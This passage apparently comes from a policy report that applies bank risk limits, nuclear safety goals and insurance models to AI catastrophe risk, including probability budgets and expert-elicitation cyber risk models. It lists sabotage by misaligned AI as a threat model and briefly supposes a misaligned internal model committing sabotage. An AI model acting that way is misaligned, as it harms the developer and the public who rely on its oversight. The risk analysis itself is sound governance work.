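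In these examples the whole is never larger than the sum of the parts, so a bank that added everything would err on the side of caution. But the VaR of a portfolio can be larger than the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose two bonds from unrelated companies each have a 4% chance of losing $100 over the next year. Each has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its 95% VaR is zero. The chance of a loss on the pair is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the VaR of the pair is $100. Two desks with VaR limits of zero could each buy one of these bonds without breaching their limits.

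*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) says that most risk management textbooks illustrate VaR with bell-curve examples, in which it works well, and so lead readers to think it always does. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) gives a more extreme counterexample, in which two independent risks each have a 99% VaR of 98 but together have one of about 203, more than the sum of 196. The cautious risk manager described earlier assumed that a block of bonds with a VaR of $6 million would add at most $6 million to the firm's total. That is reasonable for ordinary movements in interest rates, but it would be wrong for risks like Tasche's, where losses are occasionally enormous. Catastrophes caused by AI would probably be more like Tasche's risks.

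### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or whatever percentage the bank chooses. For one of the two bonds, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases in which it loses $100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average is $80. For the pair, it consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both bonds fail and 4.84% in which one does. The average is (0.16 × $200 + 4.84 × $100) / 5, or $103.20, which is well below the $160 total for the two bonds measured separately. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives a similar example, in which the expected shortfalls of a pair add up to 1,600 when measured separately, but the pair together has an expected shortfall of 1,000.

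Acerbi and Tasche proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the expected shortfall of a combined portfolio can never exceed the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls, provided the average loss is finite. (It isn't for the two risks with a VaR of 98.) The result depends on averaging exactly the worst 5% of losses. If the bank instead averaged every loss equal to or greater than the VaR, it would get $4 for one bond and about $102 for the pair, which is again more than the sum for the two bonds.

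A bank could therefore give its desks expected shortfall limits that sum to the board's total, and the firm would stay within that total however the desks' losses were related. The firm's expected shortfall would usually be below the total, because it equals the sum of the desks' expected shortfalls only when all the desks do badly together.

Tasche also shows how to divide the firm's actual expected shortfall exactly among its parts. Each part's contribution is its average loss in the firm's worst cases. Suppose the invented bank simulates 1,000 days and picks out the 25 on which the whole firm loses most. On those days the bond division loses $70 million on average, the share division loses $45 million, and the commodities division gains $5 million. These contributions add up to the firm's average loss of $110 million because they are all averaged over the same 25 days.

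On its own worst 25 days the commodities division might lose $35 million, but it gets a negative share because it tends to make money when the other divisions lose it. No division's share can exceed its stand-alone expected shortfall, so combining the divisions never increases the risk assigned to a manager. The drawback is that each share depends on the other divisions' positions. If the division that trades shares sells half its holdings, the bank's worst 25 days may change, and the bond division's share may rise even though its own positions haven't changed.

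The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, every day. They must do this for the whole bank and for each desk that uses the approach, and adjust the result to reflect a period of market stress. The rule also limits how far a bank may assume that losses in different markets will offset each other. For most risks, it averages the total from the bank's own model and the sum of separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit. If the bank's model gives $110 million and the sum is $170 million, the result is $140 million. The equal weighting is only a convention, but all banks using the approach share it, and every figure in the calculation is an amount of money.

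### A budget of probability

AI developers have neither a common unit nor an agreed rule for combining risks. Ziosi and colleagues list several methods from established risk management, including a weighted sum and a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. They find that developers' frameworks often omit such a method or don't make it explicit. They also note that economic damage, deaths, loss of trust and violations of rights may seem impossible to measure on one scale. For a bank, two opposite swaps cancel exactly, but it is much less clear that preventing some fraud cancels a slightly higher chance of an epidemic.

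A developer could avoid putting a price on different harms by counting only whether a catastrophe happens. It might define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 1,000 people, and its board might cap the yearly chance that the company's models cause one. The company could then divide this chance like a budget, thanks to a basic rule of probability called Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances:

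P(*A* or *B* or *C*) ≤ P(*A*) + P(*B*) + P(*C*)

If two events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one depends on how often they happen together. It is 2% if they never happen in the same year, 1.99% if they are independent, and 1% if they always happen together. Adding the two probabilities counts years with both events twice, so the sum can overstate the chance of at least one event but never understate it.

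Suppose the board sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 100 in a million. The company has three threat models and four AI models, which makes 12 pairings. Dividing the ceiling equally would allow each pairing about 8 in a million. A board would more likely divide it unequally, as a bank does. The table shows one such division, in chances per million per year.

| | Public flagship | Small public model | Restricted cyber model | Internal research model | Total |
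|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Cyberattacks | 15 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 35 |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | 10 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 6 | 22 | 27 | 100 |

Each column could belong to the person responsible for that model, and each row to the owner of that threat, as the AI Frontiers commentary recommended. If the person responsible for the flagship model wants another 5 in a million for cyberattacks, someone else has to give up 5 in a million. Retiring the small model would free 6 in a million.

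If every pairing stays within its allowance, the company stays within the board's ceiling, however closely the risks are related. VaR limits don't guarantee this. Unlike capability thresholds, the budget also accounts for the number of models, because each one needs its own allowance.

The budget is hard to divide much further. If 650 partners equally shared the restricted model's budget of 15 in a million for cyberattacks, each would get about 1 in 43 million, and nobody could tell whether a particular partner, such as a hospital, was within its limit. To set limits below the level of the model, the company would have to convert probability into something countable, such as tokens or accounts, much as a bank does for its traders.

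### Where the budget goes wrong

An event that kills 1,001 people uses as much of this budget as an equally likely one that kills a billion. The company could instead add up expected deaths (the chance of each event multiplied by the number of people it would kill), which add exactly. But the most extreme and least understood scenarios would dominate the total, because a 1 in a million chance of a billion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is one. Separate ceilings for different scales of harm seem better. For example, the board could allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a far smaller chance of more than a million.

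Boole's inequality also covers only the events on the list. A developer could reserve 20 in a million for threats that nobody has thought of, but the figure would be arbitrary, since no one can estimate the chance of something they can't describe. Some threats might also not fit in a single cell. For example, a criminal might combine two models that are each too weak to do the damage alone, and the developer would have to decide which allowance that scenario counts against.

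The budget is too strict for nearly identical models. Suppose all four models share a weakness, and anyone who finds it could use any of them to cause the same catastrophe. With equal allowances, the chance of that catastrophe is about 8 in a million, but the budget counts it four times, for a total of 33 in a million. The company could treat the four as one model, much as the large exposures rule treats connected borrowers as one counterparty.

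Correlation between losses makes a bank's worst days worse. Correlation between AI catastrophes instead lowers the chance of having at least one, although the one that happens may be larger.

The most serious problem is the quality of the estimates, which the next section examines. Suppose each estimate of 8.3 in a million is equally likely to be correct, a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low. The true chance is then 8.3, 0.083 or 833 in a million, which average 281. Across 12 pairings, that makes about 3,400 in a million, or roughly 1 in 300. A company that thought it was exactly at its ceiling would be running 34 times the risk its board had accepted. The errors don't cancel out, because an estimate that is a hundred times too high overstates the risk by only about 8 in a million, while one that is a hundred times too low understates it by about 825 in a million.

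Teams would also have a reason to estimate low, since a lower estimate leaves them more room under their limits. A trader has the same motive, but she can't choose the price at which the bank values her bonds.

### Accident goals for nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulators have used numerical goals for rare disasters for decades. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, describes how they arrived at these goals. Before a 1975 study, regulators had no method for calculating how safe a reactor was. They made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of protection.

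The Commission adopted a policy on safety goals in 1986. In 1987 its advisory committee arranged the goals in a hierarchy, which looks a good deal like a bank's:

- At the top, nuclear power should bring no significant additional risk to individuals or society.
- For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer.
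- A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation.
- Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and at most one such accident in ten should lead to a large release.

Even here the levels are not fully consistent. A reactor that only just met both bottom-level goals would have a large release about once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the goal above them allows.

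The 0.1% rule limits the risk a company may impose on strangers to a small fraction of the dangers they already face, which is one way to set such a limit. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor may add a yearly risk of one in 2 million for each neighbour. The rule doesn't transfer well to AI, because it limits the risk to each individual and a global catastrophe could reach everyone. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a yearly chance of one in 10,000. If it killed the whole world population, each person's risk would be 200 times what a reactor may impose on its neighbours. If it killed 10,000 people, each person's average risk would be about one in 8 billion a year, far below the limit.

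The Commission decided in 1990 not to turn the numbers into licensing requirements, because the uncertainties in the calculations were still too large. Its staff were to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, while each plant had to comply with the regulations. The Commission called the core damage figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". The 1986 policy had required mean estimates to allow for uncertainty, so a small chance that the risk is very high raises the estimate, as in the 1 in 300 example.

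An AI developer has much less reason to trust its own figures, so it probably shouldn't base release decisions on a probability budget alone. But the advisory committee thought the regulator and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals than without them, despite the limits of the calculations. A developer could reasonably expect the same benefit from a rough budget, for example when deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on biological or cyber safeguards.

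Koessler and colleagues cite Britain's nuclear regulator, which uses two thresholds for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public. It treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Two thresholds suit poor estimates better than one because the wide gap between them leaves room for judgement. However, the gap is a factor of 100, so an error of that size could still move a risk from one threshold to the other.

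Part 53, a new US rule for licensing reactors, gives companies more say by letting them propose their own risk measures and objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that some commenters had found earlier drafts too rigid, and that the Commission changed a proposal on health objectives in the final version. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lets AI developers define their own risk tiers. But a reactor company must show the regulator how its design protects the public before it gets a licence, whereas AI developers in the US need no licence to release a model.

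### No capital behind the ceiling

Setting a VaR limit too high costs a bank's shareholders money, but the bank usually survives because it holds capital. The capital requirement puts a price on risk, so if the bond desk wants larger positions, the bank has to find more capital or reduce risk elsewhere. The theory also allows for risks that would need infinite capital, and Tasche concludes that an investor must not accept them.

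Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people, and a government values each life at $10 million when deciding how much to spend on safety. The harm comes to $10 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year costs society an average of $1 billion a year, which a large developer could perhaps pay. But the developer couldn't keep $10 trillion in reserve, and the money wouldn't bring anyone back. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to order the payment or banks to make it.

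So a probability budget can limit risk, but nothing absorbs the loss if the limit turns out to be wrong. This is a reason to set the ceiling lower than a bank would, and to leave a wider margin for error.

Banking rules also penalize banks that can't measure a risk. If a bank lacks the data to model one properly, the Basel Committee requires it to calculate the loss in a stress scenario. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. For an AI developer, the maximum possible loss might be human extinction, so copying this rule literally would forbid almost everything. A milder version could require a developer with a poor estimate to count a much higher figure against its budget. Teams would then have a reason to improve their evidence instead of just arguing that the risk is small.

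A developer could also put a price on risk, as banks do through capital. According to the NRC history, the nuclear advisory committee tentatively proposed in 1980 that plants spend up to $5 million to avert one early death in an accident and up to $1 million to avert one delayed death from cancer. The committee gave slightly more weight to deaths in large accidents.

Without that extra weight, a safeguard that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million is worth $50,000 if the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, because it saves 0.01 lives on average. If the catastrophe would kill a billion, the safeguard saves 1,000 lives on average and is worth $5 billion. A company could charge its teams these prices for the risk they run. That would encourage them to make cheap improvements, but it still wouldn't create a reserve.

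### Whether to count only the added risk

A developer's budget also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two companies each have a model, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 10 in a million if neither model is released, 100 if one is, and 102 if both are, since most attackers need only one. The second company to release can say that its marginal risk is 2 in a million, well within an allowance of 8. Once both models are out, the first company can say the same, because withdrawing its model would lower the chance only from 102 to 100. By this measure each company adds 2 in a million, although together they have added 92 in a million.

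Unlike the divisions' shares of a bank's expected shortfall, these marginal risks don't sum to the total. One could divide the total of 92 using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each company adds over every possible order of release. Each company adds 90 if it goes first and 2 if it goes second, so each gets 46, far over an allowance of 8.

There is still a good case for looking at marginal risk. If the second company holds its model back, risk falls by only 2 in a million, and the world loses the model's benefits, including those to people defending computer networks. A careful company that stays out may also leave more customers to a careless one. Marginal risk is often easier to measure too, because testers can compare two models on the same tasks without knowing the absolute chance of a catastrophe.

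The argument works much better for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal who already has one capable model gains little from a second, but a misaligned model inside one company is no less dangerous because another company has one too, since each is a separate system that might commit sabotage.

Marginal risk has a serious weakness as a basis for a limit, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 8 in a million to the risk from what is already available, they add 80 in a million in total, even though no company exceeds its allowance. OpenAI partly avoids this in its biology threshold by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

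A company's marginal risk can also change without the company doing anything. If the first company in the example withdraws its model or makes it much safer, the second company's marginal risk rises from 2 to 90. The bond division's VaR similarly went over its limit when markets became more volatile, but the division could sell bonds to get back under it. A comparison with published weights is more stable because nobody can recall them, but the risk they pose may also be permanent.

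Other banks' existing loans to a shaky company do not raise a bank's own limit for lending to it, and may even make the company more likely to fail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind nevertheless both allow arguments about what competitors have released.

Marginal risk seems fair to consider when a company is deciding on a single release, but a poor basis for setting the ceiling. A ceiling should count all the risk added since a fixed date. No single company can control that total, but a regulator could set a ceiling for the whole industry and divide it among developers. With an industry ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year and five developers, each would get 1 in 50,000. If each stayed within its share, Boole's inequality would again guarantee that the total stayed within the ceiling. A sixth developer would then need a share from one of the other five.

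## Statistics and expert estimates: setting a limit with no record of losses

A limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is only as good as the company's estimates of that chance. Banks also rely on estimates, but they can check each one against the next trading day's result.

### How a bank checks its VaR model

Every evening, the invented bank's risk managers calculate a one-day 99% VaR. A day later, they record an exception if the bank lost more than that. Counting exceptions is the basic form of backtesting, which means checking a risk model's predictions against the losses that followed. An accurate model should produce exceptions on about 1% of trading days, or about 2.5 in 250 days, which is about a year.

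The number of exceptions depends partly on luck. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions in 250 days would reject 10.8% of accurate models. The supervisor would also accept 43.9% of models that understate risk so that losses exceed VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%. Because no single cut-off avoids both errors, the Committee uses three zones.

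| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.5 | Little reason for concern |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.7 to 1.92 | The model could be accurate, but probably isn't |
| Red | 10 or more | 2 | The model is almost certainly inaccurate |

The multiplier helps determine how much capital the bank needs for its trading risks, and it is a third higher in the red zone than in the green. A bank that underestimates its risk therefore faces a higher capital requirement within about a year. The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had held its end-of-day positions through the next day. The higher count decides the zone. If only actual results counted, steady income from customers' fees could hide the model's mistakes.

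Backtesting ignores the size of an exception. If VaR is $100 million, a loss of $101 million and a loss of $2 billion each count as one exception. It also works only when exceptions are fairly common. With a one-day VaR at 99.99%, the bank would expect one exception in 40 years, far too few to tell a good model from a bad one.

### What three quiet years rule out

Suppose an AI developer's board sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance that the company causes a catastrophe, and the company has gone three years without causing one. If the yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)³. Statisticians often calculate a 95% upper bound, the value of *p* at which the record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives about 63%. By this standard, three years without a catastrophe can't rule out that one is more likely than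 not in any given year.

Almost everyone believes the chance is lower than that, but for reasons that don't come from the record. Ten years without a loss would lower the bound to 26%, and a hundred would lower it to 3%. For longer records, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of years, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 years without a loss.

The record does little to settle a disagreement either. Suppose a director thinks the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Three years without a loss have a 73% chance of happening in the first case and almost a 100% chance in the second. After three such years, the director should lower the probability of the first case from 50% to about 42%.

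Counting a company's billions of harmless conversations, instead of its years without a catastrophe, does not lower the upper bound on its annual risk. A year with a billion conversations and no catastrophe puts an upper bound of about 3 in a billion on the chance of catastrophe per conversation. If the company has another billion conversations the next year, at 3 in a billion each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 95%, which is the same upper bound that comes from counting one year without a catastrophe as a single observation.

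Nuclear regulators can pool the experience of many similar reactors, so 400 reactors running for a year provide 400 reactor-years of evidence. Five AI developers with three years each without a loss would provide only 15 developer-years, which puts the upper bound on the chance of a loss at 18% per developer per year. Even that bound is optimistic because it treats all their models as alike, when a year without a loss from a model that couldn't help design a virus is weak evidence about one that can.

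Developers can backtest their predictions about smaller and more common events. If a company predicts that at most 1% of attempts to get around a safeguard will succeed, 250 independent attempts test that prediction just as well as 250 trading days test a VaR model. The company then has to work out what a 1% failure rate implies about catastrophes. Banks made a similar inference from common losses to rare ones, and their regulators eventually stopped relying on it.

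### How banks dealt with rare operational losses

Operational risk is the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and other things that go wrong in running a bank. Most of these losses are small, but a few are enormous. Rules the Basel Committee published in 2004 let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against these losses, an option called the advanced measurement approach. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, so it should fall short only once in 1,000 years.

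No bank has 1,000 years of records. The banks combined records of their own losses with those of other banks, experts' estimates for imagined disasters, and measures of how well their controls worked. They then typically fitted a curve to the recorded losses and extended it to losses they had never seen.

An invented example shows how fragile that is. A bank has 100 losses a year above $100,000, and its analysts assume that losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. They then expect ten losses a year above $1 million, and a loss above $10 billion once in 1,000 years. If they see eight losses above $1 million instead, and assume that losses ten times as large are 12.5 times as rare, the once-in-1,000-years loss falls to about $3.6 billion. If they see between 12 and 13, it rises to about $34 billion. That difference in counts could easily be luck, but it changes the estimate almost tenfold.

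In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced the approach with a standardised formula. It had concluded that the models were too complex and that banks' methods varied too much to compare, which weakened confidence in the capital figures. Two banks with similar risks could report very different requirements, and nobody could use backtesting to determine which was right.

The new formula starts from the size of the bank's business, measured mainly by its income. A bank with €2 billion of such income has a basic charge of €270 million. The formula then adjusts the charge for the bank's average losses over the past ten years. If they average €18 million a year, the charge stays the same, and if they average €36 million, it rises to about €335 million. With no losses at all, it falls only to about €146 million. So a bank with a perfect record still pays more than half. (National authorities may choose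 to ignore past losses, as the EU has.)

Supervisors still expect large banks to use scenario analysis when judging how much capital they need. In scenario analysis, experts describe a severe event, such as a large fraud by a trader or a week-long failure of the payment system, and estimate what it would cost. Stress tests also remain in use, and they share the main advantage of this method, which is that a bank can calculate its loss in a described crisis without knowing how likely the crisis is.

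### Risk models built from benchmarks and expert estimates

AI researchers are now building models similar to those the Basel Committee dropped. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Most of the core team works at SaferAI, the group that rated companies' safety frameworks. The paper estimates the expected annual damage from each kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

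They first estimated each factor for a world where attackers gain nothing from AI, using crime data mostly from before attackers adopted it widely. Experts then estimated how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from one of two benchmarks, the Cybench hacking exercises or BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark to one factor.

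In an invented example, 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, cause an average of $100 million of damage a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $506 million. Errors multiply too, so if experts estimate each factor at half its true value, their total will be a sixteenth of the true total.

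Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and give a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every estimate. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts by playing five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

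With the best AI models of autumn 2025, the expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts' stated reason for the decreases was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average. The decreases may therefore result more from the estimation method than from any effect of AI on the attackers.

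The estimates vary widely, most clearly for ransomware attacks on small companies, the one scenario that both the human and the simulated experts assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large. A developer could easily be within its ceiling according to one group and far above it according to the other.

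The human experts also disagreed, particularly about quantities and about AI models more capable than any that existed. The average of their combined estimates was higher than three-quarters of the values in the distribution because a few very high values pulled it up. A board that looked at the median would see a much smaller risk than one that looked at the average. The average seems right for a limit on catastrophes, and the nuclear safety goals also use it.

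One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large. The researchers also tested whether experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. Some did, but others widened their ranges very little.

The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. They count only economic damage, exclude new kinds of attack, and don't model extreme losses separately. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as phishing, although at least two of the nine scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and suggest using them for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. They add that publishing numbers lets other experts see exactly where they disagree.

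Another advantage of studying ransomware is that criminals attack small companies every year, so researchers could compare a model's predictions with the following year's losses. This backtest would be slow, and its data would be incomplete because victims often hide attacks, but researchers couldn't do even this much for a model of engineered pandemics.

### Trials with novices, and records of incidents

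An uplift trial tests one link in such a model directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI model or only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on a task that resembles part of a dangerous one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one of the largest such studies, in which 153 novices did laboratory work in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

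Doubling the number of people who could make a virus would matter a great deal, so a company would want to know whether AI has that effect. But a trial needs about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The participants also lacked a terrorist's motivation and time, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

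Murray and colleagues point out that some trials are impossible, such as testing how much AI helps the most capable state hackers attack espionage targets. They add that a trial can measure only existing models, whereas estimates tied to benchmark scores can at least be extended to future ones.

Incident databases record past harm but rarely how much AI use led to it. If reports of AI-assisted fraud double in a year, fraud may have doubled, more people may be using AI, or more journalists may be looking for stories. Estimating catastrophes from small incidents also has the same weakness as the operational loss models, because a slight change in the number of medium-sized events can change the estimate by a large factor.

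Better reporting would still help. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, modeled on the aviation system that lets pilots and others report safety problems confidentially. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are.

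### What insurers know about rare disasters

Insurers lose money if they price rare events too low. Their estimate of the risk from nuclear power has held up well. The 1975 government study that first calculated the safety of US reactors put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a 1981 analysis of insurance premiums, which implied that insurers put the chance at about 1 in 400. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The government's experts had been too optimistic, perhaps by a factor of around 50.

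Insurers have also failed badly. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. When COVID-19 arrived, life insurers coped fairly well because they had long planned for epidemics, but business interruption insurers took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers do well with risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, and very badly with those they haven't thought of. AI probably poses both kinds of risk.

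#### Estimating the cost of imagined disasters

After 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the programme's annual data call, in which the Treasury describes an attack that has never happened and insurers estimate what it would cost. All but the smallest insurers in the market have had to take part since 2017.

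In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crashed a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, used malware against a large cloud provider. The Treasury specified the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service would be down. An earlier scenario, involving nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

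Carpenter and colleagues want the government to describe AI disasters in the same way. They acknowledge that these disasters might be global and trigger one another, which would make them much harder to estimate than a bomb in one city. But they argue that many of the losses would resemble ones that insurers already study, since a power failure costs much the same whatever caused it. People also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and a market for terrorism insurance now exists.

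A probability budget needs both the cost of a disaster and its probability. The exercise would provide only the cost, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume the disaster has happened. Insurers also estimate what insurance would pay, not the total harm. If an insurer excludes harm caused by AI from its policies, as Trout expects many to do, it could correctly report a small loss from a disaster that did great harm.

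That half could still support a limit, because a bank's stress limits don't need a probability either. In the earlier case of a model that repeats one mistake in every software repair, the loss depends on how many hospitals and power companies use the model. A developer could set a maximum loss for that scenario and stop adding such customers once the potential loss reached it. This limit would have a unit and a ceiling, but none of the proposals goes this far.

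#### An insurer owned by the developers

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who pay its claims through their premiums and get back any surplus. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI developers. With their own money at stake, the members would enforce safety standards through the mutual, review one another's incidents and jointly fund safety research. The article argues that lawsuits alone won't do this, because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

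Trout's earlier article explains how such a mutual might come about. The law would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would bar them from using subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million, though a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of it at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cover against cyberattacks typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%.

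Those prices contain a rough estimate of risk. If an insurer charges 10% of the maximum payout a year and aims to pay out half of its premiums in claims, it expects to pay 5% of the maximum a year, equivalent to a full payout every 20 years. Much of the price is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk, so the insurer's true estimate may be lower. But a company that believed its chance of such a loss was 1 in 10,000 would have to explain why nobody would insure it at a price anywhere near that low.

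A mutual could also enforce limits by refusing to cover a member that had no stated ceiling on its risk, or by charging more when a member raised its ceiling. Rivals would have a financial reason to check each other's limits, since they would share the cost of a claim. Another way to create that incentive, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make AI companies share liability for very large harms. They might then set up a mutual voluntarily.

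One objection is that a mutual works best with many members whose losses are unrelated. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Fires could spread between houses there, but an AI mutual might have only five members, and one way around safeguards might work on all their models. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that so many businesses depend on a few AI models that their losses could come all at once. It still considers cover in the billions achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

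A second objection is that insurers can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the history of cyber insurance that pricing each company's risk will be very hard. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and its customers, would discourage the company from expanding too quickly, and that an insurer can insist on particular safeguards. But cyber insurance isn't an encouraging precedent. CSIS says it took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to check policyholders well enough to make them safer.

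The members might also prefer low premiums to strict standards, and governments might leave the job to the mutual and never build their own expertise. Trout takes the second danger seriously but argues that private rules sometimes prepare the way for public ones. In an article for LawAI, Trout discloses working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market.

The amount of cover is the hardest problem to fix. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion on the earlier assumptions, and a $2 billion policy would pay a five-thousandth of that. The insurer would also pay the same for a $3 billion accident as for a $10 trillion one, so the premium reflects the chance of losses exceeding $2 billion but contains almost no information about how far they could exceed it.

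Some of the extra money could come from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. If investors traded these bonds every day, the price would fall whenever they thought the disaster had become more likely. A developer's board could watch that price much as a bank watches the market, although investors would have no better record of past catastrophes than anyone else.

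## Capability testing: what stands in for daily market prices

A bank values its holdings every evening, so by the next morning it knows which traders are near or over a limit and which have lost money. AI developers have no market price for a model's danger, so they rely largely on capability tests. Staff or outside evaluators give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how many it completes.

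### What a daily price does for a limit

Marking to market means valuing a position at its current market price. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Prudent valuation guidance* (2019) tells banks to do this at least daily wherever they can, using independent prices at which they could readily sell. When buying and selling prices differ, the bank normally uses the one less favorable to it. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, also require banks that trade actively during the day to report how much of their limits they use during that day.

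Daily prices also make stop-loss limits possible. A stop-loss caps the money a trader may lose over a day, week or month. Suppose the invented bond trader has a weekly stop-loss of $500,000 and holds her full $50,000 per basis point. Rates move against her by six basis points on Monday and five on Tuesday, so she has lost $550,000. She never exceeded her position limit, but she has passed her stop-loss, and senior managers now have to respond by selling or hedging. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described this practice in a 1998 manual for its examiners. (The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Policy and Guidance Topics* still lists the manual's section on market risk.)

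The manual also asks examiners to check what percentage of each limit traders use over time. If a limit is far too large, activity can jump without senior managers noticing. If it is so tight that traders often exceed it, they stop taking it seriously.

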